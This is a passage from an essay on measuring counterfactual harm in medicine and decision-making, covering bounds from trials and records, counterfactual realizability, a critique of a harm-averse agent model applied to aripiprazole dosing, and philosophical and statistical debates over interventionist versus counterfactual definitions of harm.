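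| Of every 100 patients | Number | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated | Harmed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose treatment | 70 | 20 | 21 − 10 = 11 | 11 |
| Would decline treatment | 30 | 49 − 20 = 29 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 49 | 21 | 12 |

Only one of the 30 patients who would decline treatment fails to recover when treated, so treatment can harm at most one of them. The upper limit on harm drops from 21% to 12%. In an example by Mueller and Pearl, other records narrow the range to a single value.

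The subtraction is valid only if the trial and the records describe the same kind of patients, with the same preferences. Dawid and Senn think this is very unlikely in practice. They cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others with ibuprofen. The protocols were nearly identical, yet the patients in the two halves differed at the start, and so did the outcomes of those given lumiracoxib. If two halves of one study don't match, a trial and a set of hospital records are even less likely to. Some mismatches can be detected because the subtraction gives a negative number of patients, which is impossible if both sources describe the same population, but a mismatch can also give a positive number.

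### Measuring the other outcome

All of this infers the unseen outcome from other people, but in some settings researchers can come close to observing it. In a cross-over trial, each participant takes both drugs in random order. Drug companies use this design to check that a new formulation of a drug reaches the bloodstream as well as the old one does. Dawid and Senn describe a version in which each participant took both formulations twice, which let the researchers check whether the comparison differed between people. There was no evidence that it did, and the average over all participants was a better guide to an individual than that individual's own measurements.

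Cross-over trials assume that a person is the same each time they are treated, which is reasonable when measuring how a drug is absorbed but impossible when the outcome is death. The counterfactual is easier to determine for Alice's investment, because we can work out from market prices what it would have returned if the assistant had left it alone.

Until recently, most researchers assumed that these were isolated exceptions and that experiments in general can't reach counterfactual distributions. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, work out exactly which of these distributions experiments can reach. They call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions lets an experimenter draw samples from it. Their one constraint is that an individual can go through a given causal mechanism only once. A patient who takes a drug and then an antidote may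 have developed a tolerance, so Raghavan and Bareinboim treat a second attempt as an experiment on a new individual.

Some counterfactual distributions are still realizable. In one example, a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another for a scholarship. The college wants to know whether an applicant who passed the first screen but failed the second would still have failed it if they had been of another race. This question concerns one person under two conditions, but the models are separate mechanisms, so the college can put names that suggest different races on two copies of the same application and record both decisions. In simulations, the researchers trained 1,000 pairs of models to satisfy fairness measures based on ordinary interventions, and almost half still discriminated by more than 5 percentage points. Models trained on the counterfactual measure nearly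 always met the standard.

Another realizable distribution combines the treatment a patient would have chosen with the outcome under a randomly assigned treatment. The experimenter asks for each patient's preference before randomising. This directly measures, in a single group of patients, what Dawid and Senn have to infer by subtraction.

Even for an experimenter who could make any conceivable intervention, a distribution is realizable only if it never requires any variable, including those upstream of the ones in question, under two different conditions. Admission under one name and a scholarship under another pass this test, but survival with treatment and survival without it fail because they are the same variable under two conditions. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that the joint distribution of one outcome under two actions, which counterfactual harm depends on, is never realizable,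 whatever the causal graph.

Raghavan and Bareinboim quote an earlier paper by Dawid, which says that nobody can ever observe counterfactuals, "by definition". That is too strong as a claim about all counterfactuals, but the critics are right about the one needed to measure harm. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, make the same distinction for agents that learn by trial and error. They let the agent choose only among counterfactual actions that its stated experimental powers support.

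Raghavan and Bareinboim prove in their 2026 paper that the unreachable distribution can't be calculated from the reachable ones without assumptions about the form of the equations. If experiments can't sample a quantity, no combination of realizable data determines it, even with a known causal graph. The theorem assumes that no probability is exactly zero, so it doesn't conflict with the special cases in which Dawid and Senn's range narrows to a single value.

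Counterfactual data can nevertheless narrow the range enough to change a decision. The same paper simulates a counselling programme for people with a drug addiction, in which the value of counselling someone depends on their response type. Trial results and records together put the average value between −1.3 and 1.6, so it isn't clear whether to offer counselling. A second simulated experiment also records whether each participant would normally have received counselling. The value is between 5.7 and 11.6 for those who would not have received it and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would, so the best policy is to counsel only the first group.

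The remaining way to get an exact figure for harm is to assume a form for the equations. The equation is known in Alice's case, because doubling an investment doubles its return, but it is seldom known in medicine.

### The aripiprazole study

Richens and colleagues test their method on real data about aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They start from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which pools five randomised trials in patients with schizoaffective disorder. All five trials used the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, on which clinicians rate 30 symptoms from 1 to 7. The pooled curve peaks at 19.3 mg a day, where patients improve by 10.4 points more than on placebo, and declines slightly at higher doses.

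An agent that maximises expected improvement chooses a dose of 19.3 mg. The harm-averse agent of Richens and colleagues chooses 17.3 mg when the default is no drug and λ is 100. They report that a somewhat lower dose can cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the effect, and conclude that ignoring harm often leads to extreme amounts of it.

Their model gives a patient on dose a an improvement of

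y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε₀,

where f is a fixed curve, θ₁ and θ₂ are coefficients that vary at random around their averages, and ε₀ is residual noise, meaning everything about the patient's outcome that the dose does not explain. From this they derive a closed formula for expected harm:

E[h | a] = (|Δσ| / √(2π)) × exp(−ΔU² / (2Δσ²)) + (ΔU / 2) × (erf(ΔU / (√2 |Δσ|)) − 1).

Here erf is the error function, a standard function related to the bell curve. ΔU is the average gain over no drug, and Δσ is the spread of individual gains around that average. The formula assumes that individual gains follow a bell curve with this average and spread. It averages the size of the losses below zero, where the drug makes patients worse, over all patients.

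With the published parameters, ΔU is 10.40 and Δσ is 3.95 at 19.3 mg, which gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points. At 17.3 mg, ΔU is 10.31, Δσ is 3.40 and the expected harm is about 0.001 points. The lower dose therefore reduces the harm by 78% and the effect by less than 1%. A dose of about 16.3 mg reduces the harm by 90% and the effect by the 2% that Richens and colleagues report.

The residual noise ε₀ cancels out of the formula because the model uses the same ε₀ at both doses when it compares a patient's outcome on the drug with the same patient's outcome without it. Richens and colleagues say so in an appendix. But no trial supports using the same ε₀, because no patient in these trials was both on the drug and off it over the same weeks. One could equally well suppose that some or all of the noise would have been different without the drug.

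How much this matters depends on the size of the noise. Crippa and Orsini list standard deviations of 18.3 to 28.5 points for the change in symptoms in each group of patients in the five trials. The table uses 20, towards the low end, and shows the expected harm for different correlations between a patient's residual noise on the drug and off it.

| Correlation of residual noise | Harm at 19.3 mg | Harm at 17.3 mg | Reduction |
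|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Richens and colleagues) | 0.005 | 0.001 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 5% |
| 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | None |

All the rows give the same distribution of outcomes at any given dose, so they fit the trial data equally well. With independent noise, harm is more than a thousand times as large as in the original model, and the lower dose no longer reduces it. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the lower dose barely reduces harm. In the original model, an agent with a λ of 100 gives almost the full dose, but if the noise is independent, an agent with any λ above about 1.5 gives no drug.

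These figures are illustrations, and 6.9 points is not a better estimate of the harm than 0.005. Some of the noise, such as how ill the patient was at the start, would surely be the same in both cases. Another part is error in the ratings, which doesn't harm patients. Without an assumption about the correlation, the outcome distributions are compatible with any expected harm from practically zero to about 11 points. This range is the continuous-outcome equivalent of the range from 0 to 0.2 for the two treatments.

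The part of the noise that the formula keeps, the random variation in θ₁ and θ₂, is also a problem. To describe harm to patients, it would have to be variation between patients, but in Crippa and Orsini's analysis the random effects allow the curve to differ between studies. A negative gain would then mean that a whole trial population did worse on the drug than on placebo, and we can infer little from that about how often the drug makes an individual worse.

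The variances that Richens and colleagues use, 0.03 for θ₁ and 0.10 for θ₂, don't seem to describe differences between studies either. The published confidence intervals for the pooled curve at 5, 10 and 30 mg imply squared standard errors of 0.028 and 0.100 for the two average coefficients. If that is where the figures come from, the formula measures uncertainty about the drug's average effect. The intervals also imply a strong negative correlation between the two coefficients, about −0.93, whereas Richens and colleagues treat them as independent for simplicity. Including the correlation reduces Δσ at 19.3 mg from 3.95 to about 1.5. Expected harm at both doses then falls below a billionth of a point, and a λ of 100 would not change the dose.

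A doctor may still have good reason to prescribe less than 19.3 mg. Crippa and Orsini estimate that 10.4 mg produces 80% of the maximum effect, and side effects often occur at high doses. But the model's utility counts only symptom scores, so its figure for harm leaves out side effects.

Richens and colleagues include a variation meant to show a risk-averse agent doing needless harm. They suppose that conditions change so that untreated patients' outcomes become much more variable and the drug reduces this variability. They represent this by adding a noise term to the equation, η(10 − 0.5a), where η (eta) is a standard normal variable. An agent that penalises variance then chooses a dose below 19.3 mg, and they state that this lower dose does more harm.

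Whether the cautious agent does more harm, as the paper claims, depends on how one treats the noise. With a suitable weight on variance, this agent would choose 17.3 mg. If η is separate from the other noise, as in the equation, expected harm is 0.63 points at 17.3 mg and 0.88 at 19.3 mg, so the cautious agent does less harm. If one merges η and the random variation in the coefficients into a single noise term with the same total variance at each dose, expected harm is 0.14 at 17.3 mg and 0.10 at 19.3 mg, and the paper's claim holds. No trial of the drug could distinguish the two versions, even though they differ on which dose is more harmful.

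## Is there a fact about what would have happened when outcomes are chancy?

If no trial can decide between two figures for harm, one of them may be right even though nobody can find out which, or there may be no fact about which figure is right. Critics of counterfactual harm raise both objections, often together, but the two objections need different answers.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker illustrated the difference with two stories, which Hájek quotes in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. In one, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, but somebody runs off with it before they see how it landed. Tweedledee is certain it landed heads, and Tweedledum is certain it landed tails. One of them is right, although neither has any reason for his belief. In the other, the thief takes the coin before anyone tosses it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker sees little reason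 to say that either must be right. Hájek goes further and holds that both are wrong.

In the model of Richens and colleagues, every patient is either robust or not, and the doctor doesn't know which, as with the coin that landed out of sight. Suppose instead that recovery without treatment is pure chance in every patient. Then a patient who dies on treatment 2 is like a coin that was never tossed, and it is unclear what could make it true that this patient would have lived without treatment.

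### Dawid's case against potential outcomes

Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, argues that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or test assumptions about it, yet conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Dawid holds that questions about the effects of a cause, such as whether an aspirin will help my headache, never require counterfactuals. Dawid accepts that counterfactuals are relevant to questions about the cause of an effect, such as whether it was the aspirin that helped, but warns that the answer may remain ambiguous even without statistical uncertainty.

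The complaint that there is nothing to know arises because potential outcomes are supposed to exist before anyone chooses a treatment, so each patient's response to each treatment must already be settled. Dawid and Senn think this makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics fix its entire future (Laplacean determinism). Even then, they find it hard to reconcile this with a doctor's freedom to choose, or with later events that affect the outcome. A settled future also doesn't help a doctor who lacks the information to predict it.

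Dawid and Senn also argue that decisions never need potential outcomes. Suppose that recovery depends on a patient's blood group, which the doctor doesn't know. The doctor could work out the chance of recovery for each blood group and average the results, but that average is just the overall recovery rate. Dawid and Senn treat the response type as another unknown characteristic, like blood group. Every way of filling in the interior of the table for treatment 2 gives the same benefit minus harm, 0.3, so the doctor can skip the response types and compare survival rates.

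The arithmetic is right, but it counts a life saved and a life lost equally. A harm-averse doctor gives extra weight to the lives lost, so the result depends on the interior of the table. The argument therefore proves that someone who only wants as many recoveries as possible has no use for potential outcomes, which Richens and colleagues could accept, but it doesn't prove that everyone should have that goal.

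In his 2000 paper, Dawid also sets a requirement he calls Jeffreys's Law, that two models should lead to the same conclusions if no observation can distinguish them. Harm aversion violates this requirement because it favors different treatments in the original and swapped worlds, even though both give the same trial results. Dawid considers a conclusion that varies in this way arbitrary.

### The published replies

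The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published Dawid's paper with comments by other researchers. Pearl (2000) answers both complaints in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*.

Pearl compares counterfactuals to scientific laws. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different, and we can test the law even though we can't pass two different currents through a resistor at the same moment. Pearl concedes that potential outcomes look "horridly fatalistic" if a patient's name alone determines the response. They look more natural if the response depends on everything that might affect it, including biological and psychological factors that operate after the treatment. On this view, chance is only our ignorance of these conditions. Pearl notes that only quantum phenomena seem to conflict with this view.

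Dawid and Vanessa Didelez responded in 2012, in a passage that Beckers (2025) quotes in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*. They call it a very strong assumption of determinism that measuring a patient's characteristics would let us predict the response without error, and they find it an odd basis for a general theory of causality. The burden of proof seems to lie with Pearl. Deterministic laws work for resistors, which we can test repeatedly, but that is weak evidence that a patient's survival is settled in advance.

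Pearl considers whether anyone could know what would have happened. He argues that depending on untestable assumptions is harmless if conclusions about counterfactuals have no practical consequences, and that if they do have consequences, the results of acting on them will test the assumptions. Harm is a counterexample. A doctor's belief about which treatment does harm determines which drug patients get, but 80% of them survive whichever drug they get, so the results never reveal a mistake.

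Pearl also proposes a test for the question about the cause of an effect. Researchers can follow people through many headaches and see whether those whom aspirin has helped before are more likely than average to benefit from it again. The test requires that people stay the same over time, which Pearl says is testable in principle.

The test can detect stable differences between people, but it misses anything that varies from one headache to the next. Suppose that aspirin stops 80% of headaches, that half would stop without it, and that the outcome of one headache doesn't help predict the next. The test will then find that, among people whose last headache stopped after an aspirin, half of the next untreated headaches persist. It will find this whether each headache follows the table for treatment 1 or the table for treatment 2. But under the first table, only 37.5% of the headaches that stopped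 after an aspirin would have persisted without it (30 out of 80), while under the second, 50% would have (40 out of 80). Nobody can run the test when the outcome is death.

Pearl's most general reply is that science has always used unobservable ideas. He says a "pragmatic empiricist" insists on testable questions but lets theories contain whatever is useful, while a "dogmatic" one bans untestable terms and, to be consistent, should give up negative numbers. This is a good defence of using potential outcomes as a step towards something measurable, such as an average effect. But it doesn't work well for harm, because harm is the answer the doctor wants, and for a fatal disease no experiment can check it. By Pearl's own standard, a pragmatic empiricist shouldn't ask for an exact figure for harm.

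James Robins and Sander Greenland, who also commented on the paper, defended counterfactuals without requiring determinism. As Beckers describes it, they assigned each person a probability of the outcome under each action, once the model includes all the outcome's causes, and treated the outcomes under different actions as independent. Beckers later built a full theory on the same idea.

### What "would" means under chance

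Philosophers argued about the untossed coin before statisticians did. On the standard account, which Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in all of the nearest possible worlds in which A happens. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, explain that the nearest worlds match ours until shortly before A and obey the same physical laws. If those laws involve chance, equally near worlds can turn out differently. For example, a patient who got the treatment might live in some of the nearest worlds where they didn't get it and die in others.

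Suppose it is a matter of chance whether a treated patient would have survived without treatment. Stalnaker held that, without treatment, either the patient would have lived or the patient would have died. This follows from a principle called conditional excluded middle, which Lewis rejected. On Lewis's view, the patient might have died, so it is false that the patient would have lived. The patient also might have lived, so it is false that the patient would have died.

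Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, points out that researchers who use potential outcomes have sided with Stalnaker, usually without mentioning it, because writing Y(0) as a variable that must equal either 1 or 0 assumes his principle. Stalnaker defended the principle by treating each of the equally near worlds in turn as the nearest. The patient either lives or dies in whichever world we pick, so the "either-or" statement is true on every choice, even though neither half is true on every choice. This makes the notation defensible, but it doesn't supply a fact about whether this patient would have lived, which a verdict of harm needs.

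Lin also tests whether statistics needs the principle. The usual framework treats each person as having one card per action, with the outcome printed on it. Lin replaces each card with a shuffled deck, so that a person might have an 80% chance of being cured if treated, and proves that a standard method for trials in which some people ignore their assigned treatment still works with exactly the same formula. The success of such methods is therefore no evidence that each patient has a settled response. But the decks give only the chances for each action separately, not the chances of combinations of draws from different decks, so they leave the interior of the table empty.

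Hájek extends Lewis's reasoning to almost everything we say about what would have happened. According to quantum mechanics, if I jumped, there would be a minute chance that I wouldn't come down. So it is false that I would come down, although it is perfectly reasonable to say. High probability is not enough to make it true that an outcome would happen. Suppose a coin with a 99.9999% chance of heads were tossed 100 million times. If high probability were enough, each toss would land heads, so all of them would. But the chance of all heads is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so by the same rule it would also be true that they would not all land heads.

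Some philosophers, such as Stefánsson (2017) in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, posit basic facts about what would have happened, even when chance governs the outcome. Hájek rejects such facts in *Contra counterfactism*. If they exist, claims about harm have facts to describe. But Stefánsson says these "counterfacts" are unobservable, so they would not help a doctor find out whether a treatment did harm.

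Hájek's argument doesn't refute statements about chances, such as that the untossed coin would have had a 50% chance of landing heads if tossed. Hájek (2025) proposes building the whole theory of counterfactuals on conditional chances instead of nearest worlds. The question is then whether losing a chance of a better outcome counts as harm.

### Is it enough that someone would probably have been better off?

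The counterfactual comparative account of harm faces this problem. Pitcovski and Peet imagine someone who dies at 20. In three of the nearest worlds in which she survives, the rest of her life would have been worth 2, 4 or 6 units of well-being. In a fourth, a freak quantum event damages her brain and leaves her in constant pain, at −10. Her death then either deprived her of up to 6 units or spared her a life worth −10. Since some such disaster is almost always physically possible, hardly any event would definitely harm anyone.

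Pitcovski and Peet argue that the obvious repair, on which an event harms someone if they would have been better off in most of the nearest worlds where it doesn't happen, leads to verdicts that sound contradictory. Suppose Alfi must reach New York within ten hours to avoid a punishment. The flight takes two hours and the drive fifteen. He catches the flight, and an extremely improbable quantum event causes a fatal crash. On this account, catching the flight harmed him, because otherwise he would be alive. But if he had missed it, that would have harmed him too, because in most of the worlds nearest to that one where he catches the flight, it lands safely. If the pilot had been drunk and the crash inevitable, missing the flight would have benefited him. Pitcovski and Peet find it implausible that the cause of the crash should matter so much. They lean towards rejecting the comparative account,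 though they admit that they know of no other that explains why death is a harm.

A structural causal model avoids the puzzle about Alfi. It keeps the background noise the same for every action, so if we imagine that Alfi missed the flight and then ask what would have happened had he caught it, the answer is again that it crashes. The harm one action does relative to another always equals the good the second does relative to the first.

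The "most worlds" rule also works badly for adding up harm. Suppose that a drug kills 1,000 people, each of whom had a 51% chance of living without it. The rule counts all 1,000 as harmed, although only about 510 would have been expected to live. If the chance had been 49%, the rule would count nobody. The calculation has to use the probability itself, not just whether it exceeds 50%. The formula of Richens and colleagues does this, and gives a patient who dies on treatment 2 a harm of 0.5.

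The figure of 0.5 can mean two different things. Of every 1,000 patients on treatment 2, 200 die. If robustness is a settled fact, the treatment killed 100 of them and the other 100 would have died anyway, though we can't tell which are which. If survival without treatment is pure chance, each of the 200 lost a 50% chance of living. The formula gives an expected harm of 0.1 per patient either way. But someone who cares about harm because each victim could complain may feel differently about 100 people with a full complaint than about 200 with one half as strong.

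The formula also needs the probability that the patient would have lived otherwise, given that the patient died on the treatment. If there is a settled fact about what would have happened, the death can be evidence about it, as it is on treatment 1. It is less obvious what we can learn from a death about a chance process that never took place.

### Beckers's compromise

Pearl turns any probabilistic model into a deterministic one by adding an unobserved variable that records each individual's response type. He assumes that one of the many distributions of response types that fit the outcome rates is the true one. Beckers replies that being able to add such a variable doesn't show that there is a fact about what would have happened. Beckers accepts Pearl's assumption whenever the variable describes something real, such as an individual's robustness, but denies that it always does.

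Beckers therefore considers only models that satisfy two conditions. Every variable must stand for a real property, and the model must be causally complete, so that no cause outside it makes any further difference to the outcomes. Whatever uncertainty remains is then chance. Beckers gives each outcome one potential outcome for every setting of its causes and makes all of these independent of one another. The joint distribution follows from the margins by multiplication. For patients who share the same causes u,

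expected harm of a = P(dies | a, u) × P(lives | default, u),

and averaging over u gives the harm for the whole population. Beckers shows that one can get the same answer without potential outcomes. We set the probability of what actually happened to 1 and leave the probabilities under every other action as they were. A patient who died on treatment 2 would still have had a 50% chance untreated.

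For the two treatments, the answer depends on what the model includes.

| Included besides the treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The 95% accurate blood test | 0.019 | 0.1 |
| Robustness | 0 | 0.1 |

With nothing else included, both treatments have a harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If that model is complete, a harm-averse doctor has no reason to prefer either treatment. With the blood test included, the harm of treatment 1 is 0.019 in both groups. It kills 2% of those who test positive, who have a 95% chance of living untreated, and 38% of those who test negative, who have a 5% chance. Once the model includes robustness, the harm of treatment 1 falls to zero. In the original world, robustness is a real cause, so Beckers's conditions rule out the models in the top two rows. Someone who mistook either of them for a complete model would get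 a precise but wrong figure for the harm of treatment 1.

Assuming independence changes nothing in the bottom row. Robustness already makes the untreated outcome certain there, so the range that Dawid and Senn derive shrinks to a single value. The assumption matters only where the outcome is still chancy once the model includes every cause.

In those cases it changes the impossibility theorem. Richens and colleagues prove the theorem by varying φ, the extra dependence between a patient's outcomes under two actions. In a complete model, φ must be zero among patients with the same causes, so two environments with the same causes and outcome rates can't differ in harm. The original and swapped worlds differ only because robustness is a real property that the trial didn't record. This is of little help to a doctor, who can't tell from the trial results whether such a property exists.

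Beckers concedes to Dawid that determinism is not a general truth and that potential outcomes under actions nobody took are "nothing but artificial artefacts" of the mathematics. Independence is a formal device for making them irrelevant, and Dawid suggested the same assumption in 2000 for models that include all the relevant causes. Pearl gets definite counterfactual probabilities, and so a definite amount of harm, in a world with real chance, but he doesn't get a way to measure harm from a trial, because the amount depends on the claim that the model is complete. Beckers admits that this claim is very hard to establish in practice and expects the theory to be most useful for human-built systems such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

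Beckers's argument that chance can be real even in a deterministic world is less convincing. Suppose a cause with several possible values fully determines an outcome, but we describe the cause only by whether it has one particular value. When it doesn't, the outcome is uncertain. Beckers proves that adding another real variable can't restore certainty, because it would split a value that has no parts. But we could restore it by going back to the original cause. Beckers replies that nobody has a non-circular criterion for choosing the right variables. Even if that's true, the finer description can imply a different amount of harm from the coarser one. Beckers considers deriving the coarse model's counterfactuals from the finer model but leaves the idea for later work.

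Independence also has an awkward consequence when outcomes are truly chancy. Suppose that every untreated patient has a 50% chance of living and that a sugar pill leaves this chance unchanged. If the pill counts as a separate action, its harm is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, with an equal benefit. An agent with a λ of 1 would refuse to give it. It would also refuse any treatment that raised every patient's chance of living from 50% to less than about 67%. A Russian roulette example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil raises a similar difficulty. If we count the sugar pill and no treatment as the same action, the pill's harm disappears, although nothing about the patients has changed.

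## Can harm be defined by what experiments measure?

People who doubt that there are facts about unobserved outcomes may still want doctors to do no harm. For them, Sarvet and Stensrud offer a definition of harm that uses only interventional quantities, which experiments can measure. Judea Pearl and Scott Mueller objected that this approach misses harm that counterfactual reasoning can reveal, and the exchange that followed settled part of the question.

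### Interventionist harm

Sarvet and Stensrud say that an action a does interventionist harm to a patient if

E[U | a, l] < E[U | ā, l],

where ā is the default action and l stands for the patient's relevant features. In words, the patient gets an action whose expected outcome is worse than the default's, given what the doctor knows about the patient. Sawant and Stensrud (2026), in *Counterfactual harm: a counter-argument*, extend the definition to any number of treatments, with the current standard of care as the default.

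A patient's relevant features are the largest set of features that meets three conditions:

- Each feature has a definite value before treatment.
- Someone has measured it in this patient.
- The doctor knows whether patients with this set of features do better or worse on average with the treatment.

Age or the result of a blood test can be relevant. A response type can't, because nobody can measure it.

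Treatment 2 raises the chance of survival from 50% to 80% for a patient who has not had the 95% accurate blood test for robustness, so prescribing it does no interventionist harm. If a patient has tested positive, prescribing treatment 2 does interventionist harm because it lowers the chance of survival from 95% to 80%.

Whether a treatment counts as interventionist harm depends on the doctor's choice, not on what happens afterwards. A patient who tests positive and gets treatment 2 has suffered interventionist harm even if they live, while a robust patient who never had the test and dies of the allergy has not. It also depends on how much the doctor has found out, so a doctor who never orders the test can't do interventionist harm with treatment 2. The definition therefore has to be paired with a separate rule about which tests a doctor ought to order.

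A definition of harm based on what experiments measure sometimes doesn't give a clear answer. Suppose a drug helps men on average and hurts people over 70 on average, but nobody has studied men over 70. For a 75-year-old man, the definition can use sex or age, but not both together. Neither set of characteristics is larger, and they give opposite answers about whether the drug would harm him.

### The argument from due care

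Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang interpret "first, do no harm" in terms of response types. On their reading, withholding a treatment from a patient it would kill is worth more than giving it to a patient it would save. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that either decision saves one life, and argue that medical ethics uses a different idea of harm.

Sarvet and Stensrud start from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who treat "first, do no harm" as the principle of nonmaleficence. This principle also forbids imposing risks of harm, and when outcomes are uncertain, a doctor violates it by departing from a standard of due care. In modern medicine, due care often allows any treatment that trials have found to be no worse on average than the accepted one. A doctor can meet that standard with a treatment that kills some patients who would have lived on the accepted one.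 They conclude that if nonmaleficence requires only due care, the harm in the maxim can't be counterfactual harm. By this reasoning, a doctor may prescribe treatment 2 even where treatment 1 is the standard, because both save 80% of patients.

The weak step in this argument is inferring that the doctor did no harm because the doctor did nothing wrong. A drug can kill a patient even though it was the right drug to prescribe, and most people would say that it harmed that patient. In *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics*, Fritzsche and Unruh (2026) separate whether someone suffers harm from whether someone else is responsible for it. Whether the doctor took due care bears on responsibility.

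Fritzsche and Unruh also find that medical ethicists rarely define harm, even when they apply the principle of nonmaleficence. They discuss a man on life support after a major stroke. He would survive with permanent impairments, and nobody knows his wishes. A neurologist who compares his condition with what it would be if life support stopped sees no harm in continuing, because the alternative is death. The patient's partner compares it with his life before the stroke and may see continuing as harmful, as may an ethicist who asks only whether he is badly off now. Since people at one bedside can understand harm in three ways, medical practice has hardly settled on the interventionist definition. Due care is more convincing as an account of what doctors owe their patients, since nobody can take care to avoid an effect that nobody could foresee.

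### A harm that the trial missed

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, it works equally well in women and men. The manufacturer then surveys patients who could choose whether to take the drug, and finds that 70% of each sex took it.

| Survival | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| In the trial, with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| In the trial, without the drug | 21% | 21% |
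| In the survey, those who took the drug | 27% | 70% |
| In the survey, those who declined it | 70% | 70% |
| In the survey, everyone | 40% | 70% |

The trial alone shows only that the probability of harm is between 0 and 0.21 for each sex. Adding the survey narrows it to exactly 0.21 for men and 0 for women.

The drug would harm 21% of men, meaning that they would die with it but survive without it. When men choose for themselves, 70% survive, but only 49% would survive if all of them took the drug. At least 21% of men must therefore survive when they have the choice and die when everyone takes the drug. These must be men who decline it when they can choose, because the others take it either way. The share harmed can't be above 21% either, because only 21% of men would survive if none of them took the drug.

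Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should not hesitate to take the drug, but that a man has a 49% chance of benefiting and a 21% chance of dying because of it. In a later commentary, they called a counterfactual approach "vital for effective decision-making policies". If they are right, a doctor who looks only at average effects sees a gain of 28 percentage points for both sexes and misses the danger to men.

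### The treatment each patient would have chosen

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that this comparison is unfair because Mueller and Pearl use the survey only in the counterfactual analysis. The survey also shows which treatment each patient would choose. Like age, this intended treatment is an ordinary feature of the patient. It exists before anyone gives the drug, and a doctor can learn it by asking, so it can be a relevant feature.

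The trial did not record what its participants would have chosen, but Dawid and Senn's subtraction gives the missing figures. Of every 100 men, 70 choose the drug and 49 of them survive. According to the trial, 49 would survive if all 100 took it. The men who choose the drug account for all 49, so none of the 30 who decline it would survive on it. Likewise, the men who decline it account for all 21 who would survive if nobody took it, so none of the 70 who choose it would survive without it.

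| Of every 100 men or women | Number | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose the drug | 70 | 49 | 0 |
| Men who would decline it | 30 | 0 | 21 |
| Women who would choose the drug | 70 | 19 | 0 |
| Women who would decline it | 30 | 30 | 21 |

The drug lowers survival from 70% to zero among men who would decline it. This is interventionist harm, and finding it doesn't require comparing two outcomes in the same man. These men make up 30% of men, so a loss of 70 percentage points among them comes to 21% of all men, which is Mueller and Pearl's figure. Among women, the drug raises survival both in those who would take it and in those who would decline it.

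The interventionist analysis is also more useful to a doctor, because it shows which men are in danger. Mueller and Pearl urge researchers to look for a marker that identifies the men whom the drug would kill, and calculate that 70% of men could then survive. The men's preferences are such a marker. If doctors give the drug only to men who want it, 70% of all men survive (49% who take it and 21% who don't), compared with 49% if every man takes it. A doctor with a λ of 2 who knew only the overall probabilities of benefit and harm would give it to no man, and 21% would survive. For women, preferences should not change the decision, because even those who would decline the drug would all survive if they took it.

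Sarvet and Stensrud show that this connection holds in general. Adding the survey raises the minimum harm provable from the data only when one preference group gains on average and the other loses. Those are also the cases where a doctor can save more patients by asking what they want.

### When the two analyses agree

Their Proposition 1 states that the two analyses prove harm in exactly the same cases. Proving counterfactual harm here means showing that its probability is above zero in every table that fits the data.

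- With a trial alone, one can prove counterfactual harm if and only if the treatment lowers average survival.
- With a trial and records of what people choose, one can prove it if and only if the treatment lowers average survival among those who would choose it or among those who would decline it.

This is because the minimum harm in a group is its fall in survival, if any. The minimum for everyone is the sum of the two groups' minimums, so it is above zero only if survival falls in at least one group. The analyses therefore agree on the minimum amount of harm as well as on whether there is any.

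In the men's data, everyone in one group would die on the drug and everyone in the other would die without it, but the result doesn't depend on such extremes. Suppose that 45 of the 70 men who choose the drug survive, and 18 of the 30 who decline it. The same subtraction shows that only 4 of those 30 would survive on the drug. So at least 14% of all men, and at most 21%, would die on the drug but live without it. The exact figure is now unknown, but both analyses still prove harm.

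Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that counterfactual logic is "entirely unnecessary" for detecting harm. Mueller and Pearl had compared it to imaginary numbers, which mathematicians use to prove results about real ones. The comparison fits Sarvet and Stensrud's conclusion quite well, because anything that data prove about counterfactual harm must ultimately be a statement about the data. For example, Jin Tian and Pearl used counterfactuals to derive the limits on harm, but the lower limit can be written without them.

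The proposition rests on four assumptions:

- A treatment leads to the same outcomes, on average, whether a patient chose it or was assigned it.
- The trial assigns treatments at random.
- Outside the trial, everyone gets the treatment they intend to have.
- People inside and outside the trial have the same mix of intentions and potential outcomes.

Mueller and Pearl can't object to these, because their own calculation also treats the trial and the survey as describing the same population. But Dawid and Senn think trials and records rarely match so well, and Mueller and Pearl say in a footnote that people who run trials usually report only the difference between the treated and untreated groups. If only that difference, 28 points here, carries over to the men in the survey, neither analysis could prove any harm. The drug might then kill anywhere from none to 30% of men who would have lived,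 and men who decline it might do better on it.

Preferences would also have to keep indicating how patients would respond to the drug. In Mueller and Pearl's story, rumours of unexpected deaths may have put some men off the drug. If the rumours died down, men the drug would kill might start asking for it, and a doctor who relied on their preferences would give it to them.

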